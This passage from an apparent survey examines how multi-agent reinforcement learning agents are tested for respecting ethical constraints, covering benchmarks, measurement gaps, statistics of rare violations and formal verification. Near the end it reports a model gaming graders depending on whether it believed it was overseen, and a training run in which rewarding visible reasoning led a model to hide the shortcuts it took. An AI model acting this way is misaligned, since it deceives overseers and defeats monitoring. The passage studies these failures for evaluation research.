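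Agents that trained together may cooperate only with one another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test suite designed to detect this. It separates the physical environment, called the substrate, from the background population, a set of agents that the testers supply. The agents under test, called the focal population, know the substrate but have never encountered the background population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes this setup as a test of how well agents cope with unfamiliar individuals without further training. In some scenarios the focal agents are the majority and are joined by a few unfamiliar agents, while in others they join an established group as visitors.

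The first version had over 80 scenarios, and the later one has more than 250. Leibo and colleagues reported that the tests revealed weaknesses that training scores had not. The score is the average return of the focal agents and leaves out what happened to the background population, so focal agents that exploit strangers can score well.

According to *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' report, the 2023 competition aimed to test whether agents can adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later examined what the scores measured. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it was meant to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely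 each entry was to have each ability, and how well it did when a scenario didn't require one.

Although the contest was meant to reward cooperation, scores apparently depended in large part on how well agents gathered points alone, and this was mainly where the top entries stood out. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions than some higher-scoring ones. The winner used a hand-written strategy tailored to particular substrates. The analysis is limited because some labels always appeared together and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly.

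Melting Pot remains the starting point for newer suites, but it is slow to run. Training agents on one of its games took about 150 hours with a standard software library, while training on the SocialJax version took three hours on the same machine. SocialJax took most of its games from Melting Pot but doesn't test agents with unfamiliar agents in the same way.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to agents built from language models. In the 2024 contest it describes, 25 teams wrote software around one shared model, and the agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes or negotiated an alliance between villages. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline. Needing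 to persuade others, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The shared model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, was small, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, though the finding about which situations are hardest may hold up better.

### Learning a norm that nobody states

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether agents follow a norm, which return in a social dilemma doesn't show. A newcomer enters a small community, such as a café with six to ten agents, where everyone is subject to an unstated norm. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm by watching others and making mistakes. It then must complete two errands in new episodes without further learning.

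There are 50 norms in four families: where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they should queue, and who may use a seat or a door. The researchers made the norms arbitrary so that a language model could not simply recall them from its training data. The main measure, joint success, requires the newcomer to finish both errands without a single violation. On the layout where the newcomer had learned the norm, the results were:

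| Newcomer | Errands completed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| DQN, trained separately for each norm | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows make the others easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol can usually obey a norm once it knows it, so most of its failures come from not working out what the norm is. By design, the shortest route in every episode breaks the norm, so the planner that ignores the norm scores zero. An agent that stands still would also score zero because it completes no errands, so this scoring avoids the problem with MoralityGym's random agent.

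The DQN agents trained for a million steps on each norm. They completed every errand without penalties for violations and collisions, but only about one in ten with them. Like the agents in *RLVP*, they probably avoided penalties by doing very little. The best human result for each norm averaged 88%, but this average covers only half the norms and leaves out the weaker participants.

The language models learned mostly from their own mistakes. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but revised the assumption only after being punished for one of its own moves. An agent that learns this way has to violate a norm to learn it, which would matter if the norm protected somebody. Fine-tuning a small model raised its joint success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%,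 but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Li and colleagues also measured how the newcomer affects the other agents in the community. Weaker models made them take longer routes and lowered their average reward. However, these other agents follow scripts, so NormGym, like MoralityGym, tests one agent at a time. Its norms are arbitrary, so it tests whether an agent can fit in, not whether the community's norms are good.

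### What each measure leaves out

The shared store shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose A and B follow one of four patterns for ten days, each wrongly taken apple brings an ethical reward of −1, and C can survive five hungry days but not ten. Without discounting, the results are:

| Pattern | Violations | Ethical return, A and B together | Apples gained by A and by B | C's hungry days | Does C survive? |
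|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither takes | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both take on the same five days | 10 | −10 | 5 and 5 | 5 | Yes |
| They take on alternate days | 10 | −10 | 5 and 5 | 10 | No |
| A takes every day | 10 | −10 | 10 and 0 | 10 | No |

Violation counts and ethical return don't distinguish between the last three patterns, even though C lives in one and dies in the other two. Joint success is even cruder because it counts both one violation and ten as failure, but an agent can't raise its score on this measure by giving up its task.

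Measuring survival distinguishes the second pattern from the third, but five hungry days score the same as none. The measure had the same limitation in the Ethical Gathering Game, and it is most useful when an agent is close to dying.

Inequality between A and B is zero in the first three patterns. It would also be zero if both had starved, so it has to be paired with a measure of how much people have. Including C can still mislead if researchers count only apples from the store. The first pattern would then look the most unequal, because C receives all of those apples and the count leaves out A's and B's own trees.

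Welfare, measured as the learners' total return, is 0 when they leave C's food alone and 10 in every other pattern. SocialJax and Melting Pot both use similar return-based measures, which is reasonable when everyone affected is a player with a reward. Like the utilitarian reward for A and B, this measure leaves out a bystander such as C unless the designer adds C's condition to the total.

No column in the table shows who caused C's hunger. MoralityGym comes closest with its norm against personal harm, but none of these suites calculates counterfactual harm or divides responsibility among agents. Nor do they test several learners against stated norms, because MoralityGym and NormGym test only one agent and SocialJax, which has several learners, states no norms. A team that trains several agents with restraining bolts, cost budgets or a penalty for harm therefore still has to build its own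 test.

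## Why a good score does not show that agents respect a constraint

Even a team that builds its own test can misread the result. The random agent that scored 0.955 in MoralityGym had learned nothing about ethics, and trained agents can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the constraint. Most of these problems can be partly solved, usually with a different kind of test. Formal verification uses proof instead of testing, but so far it works only for small systems.

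### Testing with the training signal

Suppose a camera records the two-apple store, and the designer fines A and B for every apple it records them taking. The camera doesn't work in the dark, so A and B learn to take apples at night, and C goes hungry. If the designer then tests them by counting the violations recorded by the same camera, the count is zero.

Published tests can also miss violations that don't lower the reward. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) run trained agents from chosen starting positions and count a failure when the total reward falls below a threshold. They derive the threshold from the rewards that the same agents earn in ordinary episodes, so a failure is an episode with an unusually low reward for those agents. Agents that starve C every day would pass if their reward leaves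 C out.

Gross and colleagues note that a tester could use a separate check for unsafe events instead. This check must be chosen with some care. Two of their four environments have a built-in condition that ends the episode, but it was met in every episode they recorded, so it couldn't distinguish good tests from bad ones.

The best remedy is a measure that was not used in training and comes from a different source. Counting C's meals would reveal the night thefts even if the camera missed them. But if the designer keeps retraining the agents until C's meal count looks right, that count becomes part of the training, and the designer needs another measure.

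Average reward can also hide failures that the reward does take into account. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) examined agents that had learned to cross an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and performed well in training. In about 13% of the memory states that could arise, the agent chose an action that eventually led to a collision. The calculation doesn't weight memory states by how often they occur, so this figure isn't the crash rate in ordinary use.

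### Violations too rare to see

Suppose A and B complete 2,000 test episodes and C never goes hungry. If the true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 3/2000 = 0.15%.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00, and dividing 3 by the number of clean episodes gives the upper limit for any large test. Over a million episodes, a rate of 0.15% means about 1,500 violations. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, but a test can easily miss smaller rates too. At a true rate of 0.05%, or 500 violations per million episodes, a test of 2,000 episodes has a 37% chance of showing no violations. Lowering the upper limit to one violation per million episodes would take about three million clean episodes.

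General-purpose formulas give looser bounds. After 2,000 episodes without a violation, the interval that Adalat and colleagues used for their temporal formulas would only put the violation rate below about 3%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many. Marzari and Marchesini use the inequality behind this interval and acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples.

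A tester can get a lower limit by testing the situations where violations are likely. Suppose A and B might take C's food only in a drought, which affects one episode in a hundred. After 2,000 drought episodes without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.15% of drought episodes, or 15 per million episodes overall. That is 100 times lower than the limit from 2,000 random episodes without a violation, but the tester has to know in advance which situations are risky.

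Gross and colleagues propose DisQ, a method for finding dangerous starting states automatically. Teammates that learn from one shared reward should have roughly the same estimate of the return. If one agent's estimate for its best action is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of them is wrong about what the team will do. DisQ can check this gap without simulation, and it filters out starting states where the gap does not exceed a calibrated threshold before running tests. In most configurations across four environments, DisQ exposed more failures than random sampling or a genetic search without the filter.

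DisQ uses only the starting state, and it requires agents that estimate action values and share a reward. A and B each gather for themselves, so they have no reason to expect the same return. Even teammates could agree perfectly on a plan that starves C. A tester who searches for failures also can't tell how often they occur without knowing how common the selected states are.

### Unfamiliar partners

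Suppose the store holds three apples and C needs two. During training, A's partner never takes an apple, so A learns to take one every day, which harms nobody. Another agent, trained with a similar partner, learns the same thing. If the designer puts the two together, C goes hungry every day, although neither agent harmed anyone during training.

Experiments in the cooking game Overcooked show how such gaps arise. In *PopGen* (2026), some agents trained with partners that usually fetched the onions. These agents rarely had to fetch any, and with new partners they fetched none. Training with a larger and more varied set of partners, on the same training budget, raised the team's reward when an agent played with its worst new partner. For an ethical constraint, the result with the worst partner is a better guide than the average result, which can hide one pairing in which C always starves.

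*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tested agents with people they had never met. Its method trains a model on a population of simulated players, then uses the model to generate more partners for training. On one kitchen layout, the resulting agents scored 88 with human partners, compared with 64 for the best method that trained directly on a simulated population. According to the paper, the method can fail if the original players are too alike. One population on this layout never discovered the recipes that use tomatoes.

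An agent's training partners can also determine whether it learns to exploit others. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents learned to extort a training partner that adapted within each episode but did not learn between episodes. When two of these extorting agents then trained together, they moved towards cooperation. Agents trained from the start with a mix of learners and simple fixed strategies also came to cooperate.

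All three experiments measure the players' own rewards, so they show that agents behave differently depending on which other agents are present, but not that a bystander would be safe. A designer can use the same methods but count the days C goes hungry instead of the players' rewards. Smith and colleagues vary the mix of agents while keeping the rules the same, which makes it easier to attribute a change in the result to how the tested agent treats its partners.

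The number of partners matters more than the number of episodes. If a tester runs a thousand episodes with each of 20 new partners and sees no harm, the sample is still only 20 partners. By the same calculation as before, up to 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14% of possible partners could lead the agent to do harm. This limit holds only if the tester drew the 20 at random from the partners the agent will actually meet.

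### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

Suppose C needs the store only on days when its own cupboard is empty, and on those days it also raises a flag. A can see both the cupboard and the flag, and it learns to take apples only when C doesn't need them. We can't tell from training which one A goes by, because the flag is up exactly when the cupboard is empty. If A goes by the flag, its restraint isn't a fitting response to C's need, and it would take apples C needs on a day when the wind blew the flag down.

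| C's cupboard | Flag | If A goes by the cupboard | If A goes by the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Up | Leaves the store alone | Leaves the store alone |
| Full | Down | Takes | Takes |
| Full | Up | Takes | Leaves the store alone |
| Empty | Down | Leaves the store alone | Takes, and C goes hungry |

Ordinary training and testing include only the first two rows. To create the third, a tester fills the cupboard but leaves the flag up, which changes the causal fact and keeps the cue. If A still holds back, it is following the flag. In the fourth row, the tester keeps the need but removes the cue, and can then see the harm directly. In a simulator, the tester can replay the same day with the same random numbers, so any change in A's action comes from the intervention.

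The presence of other agents can be a cue too. If A has learned to hold back only when B is nearby, removing B will show this.

*why do models task game* applies this kind of reasoning to language models that satisfy a grader without doing what the task was for. DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and partial credit all affected whether it did this. A model may therefore behave well in a test because it is being tested, so testers also need episodes in which the model believes nobody is checking.

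Intervention tests can separate only the cues a tester thinks of, and ten yes-or-no cues already have 1,024 combinations. Designers can partly prevent the problem by raising and lowering the flag at random during training, so it no longer predicts C's need. If A cannot see the cupboard, it would then have no cue to C's need, and the designers would have to give it better observations.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

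Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not determine what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that make prediction easier for an observer. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every action in the training environment. The observer also knows those effects but can't see the model.

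In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Two internal models fit everything observed before the change but lead to opposite choices after it:

| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, in both models | 40% | 60% |
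| After the change, in the first model | 20% | 80% |
| After the change, in the second model | 80% | 40% |

The paper derives exact limits on such disagreements. Let Z be blood pressure, z the level at which the drug fixes it, and Y = 1 a good outcome. In the agent's model, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 after the change is at least

P₁(Z = z, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under the two treatments. Here this comes to 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation with the treatments swapped gives −0.8, so treatment 1 could look anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

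The range is wide because only 40% of patients had that blood pressure to begin with. If 90% had, and treatment 1 always worked for them and treatment 0 never did, the lower limit would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the observer could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

Replacing B with an agent that always takes is an intervention of the same kind, so an observer may not be able to predict from A's record with the old B how A will act with the new one. If A learns only that B's policy will change, not how, another theorem implies that the observer can't rule out any action by A. Observing A under several different interventions narrows the possibilities, which is another reason to run tests like the one with the flag.

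Bellot and colleagues also ask what an observer can infer about the agent's own view of its actions. Under one definition of fairness, an agent is fair if it believes that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. An observer can never establish from the agent's behaviour that it believes otherwise, or that it comes close to being fair by this standard.

For harm, behaviour gives a range. The paper defines harm as Richens and colleagues do, by comparison with a default action. If the chosen action succeeds with probability E and the default with probability E₀, this definition implies

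max(0, E₀ − E) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(E₀, 1 − E).

The limits printed in the theorem are different and seem to be a slip. They give a harm of 1 when both actions always succeed, but the paper's definition gives 0.

When A sends C to the neighbour, E is 0.8 and E₀ is 0.5, so A's own belief about the harm can lie anywhere in the same range as before, 0 to 0.2. A would act the same whether it believed that sending C away does no harm or that it makes C go hungry on a fifth of all days. Telling these beliefs apart takes evidence about A's internal model, so the paper favours designing or inferring such models directly.

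### Training that changes only what agents display

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to look for misconduct. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run in which the reward also depended on this reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

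Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that tying the reward to the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

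This result comes from one language model in a small run that was not part of any production model, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. The mechanism could easily arise among several agents, though. Suppose A and B exchange messages, and the designer penalizes them for any message about taking apples. The easiest way for them to avoid the penalty is to stop sending such messages and keep taking apples. The best remedy is to leave the messages out of the reward, use them only for monitoring, and regularly check them against C's meals.

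### What formal verification can prove

A test checks only a sample of situations, whereas a proof can cover every situation of a given kind. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides proofs about neural policies into two main types. A step-wise proof shows that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden action. For example, it could show that A never takes when it sees two apples or fewer, for any sensor noise within stated limits.

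One common method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can reach. Suppose a tiny network takes an apple only if 2x − y is positive, where x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 3 and 4. The largest possible value is 2 − 3 = −1, so the network never takes the apple. In bigger networks the calculated ranges become too wide, because the simplest version of the method ignores how values depend on each other. For example, it calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. Verifiers then split the inputs into smaller regions and repeat the calculation on each one, which in the worst case takes exponentially many calculations.

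A multi-step proof shows that none of the action sequences it covers reaches an unsafe state. It needs a model of the environment, as did Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's check of one agent's obligations. The number of possibilities also grows quickly with the number of steps.

Separate proofs about each agent may not show that the team respects a constraint. At the three-apple store, a verifier could prove that A and B each take at most one apple, and only when they see three. But C still goes hungry if A and B take their apples at the same moment. Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when separate proofs guarantee a team's safety.

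Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, check simulated drones together, but they replace the neural networks with simpler copies:

1. They train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to imitate each drone's network. The trees choose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.
2. They translate the trees into a probabilistic model that a model checker can analyse.
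3. For each pair of drones, the checker computes the probability of a collision. The behaviour of the other drones comes from estimates based on 1,000 simulated runs.
4. They add up the results for all pairs, because the probability of any collision is at most the sum over the pairs.

The results therefore apply to the trees and depend on estimates of how the other drones behave. In a 200-step episode, a tree would differ from its network about four times. Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in simulation to check whether the results also held for them, and the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. For collisions among seven drones, the sum over pairs was 0.41% and the simulated rate was 0.38%. This is good evidence, but the step from trees to networks again relies on testing rather than proof.

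These two papers give a rough idea of the sizes that current methods can handle:

| System | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 4-by-4 grid, 4 memory units | Exact calculation | 223 seconds |
| One agent, 8-by-8 grid, 8 memory units | Exact calculation | 1,051 seconds |
| One agent, 16-by-16 grid, 12 memory units | Exact calculation | Unfinished after 45 minutes |
| Two agents pushing a box, 20-by-20 grid | Sampling | 1.7% violations, within 2.1 points |
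| Three drones | Joint check of the trees | Feasible, 0.10% collisions |
| Five to seven drones | Pair-by-pair check of the trees | Feasible, below the 1% limit |
| Ten drones | Pair-by-pair check of the trees | Projected sum of about 1.35% |

Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a harmless risk of 0.03% per pair adds up to 1.35%. This exceeds the 1% limit, so the method can no longer show that the group is safe. Checking nearby drones in clusters might help.

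The sampling result in the fourth row comes from Marzari and Marchesini, whose method learns which memory states can occur, samples from those and returns an estimate in a fraction of a second. The margin of error is larger than the estimate, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to almost 4%. The estimate also describes only the worse of the two agents, and the chance that at least one of them fails can be higher.

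Every multi-agent system in the table is a cooperative team. A and B each want apples for themselves, so a verifier would also have to consider how each might respond strategically to the other. According to Marzari and colleagues, this fundamentally changes what a proof has to establish and how hard it is to compute.
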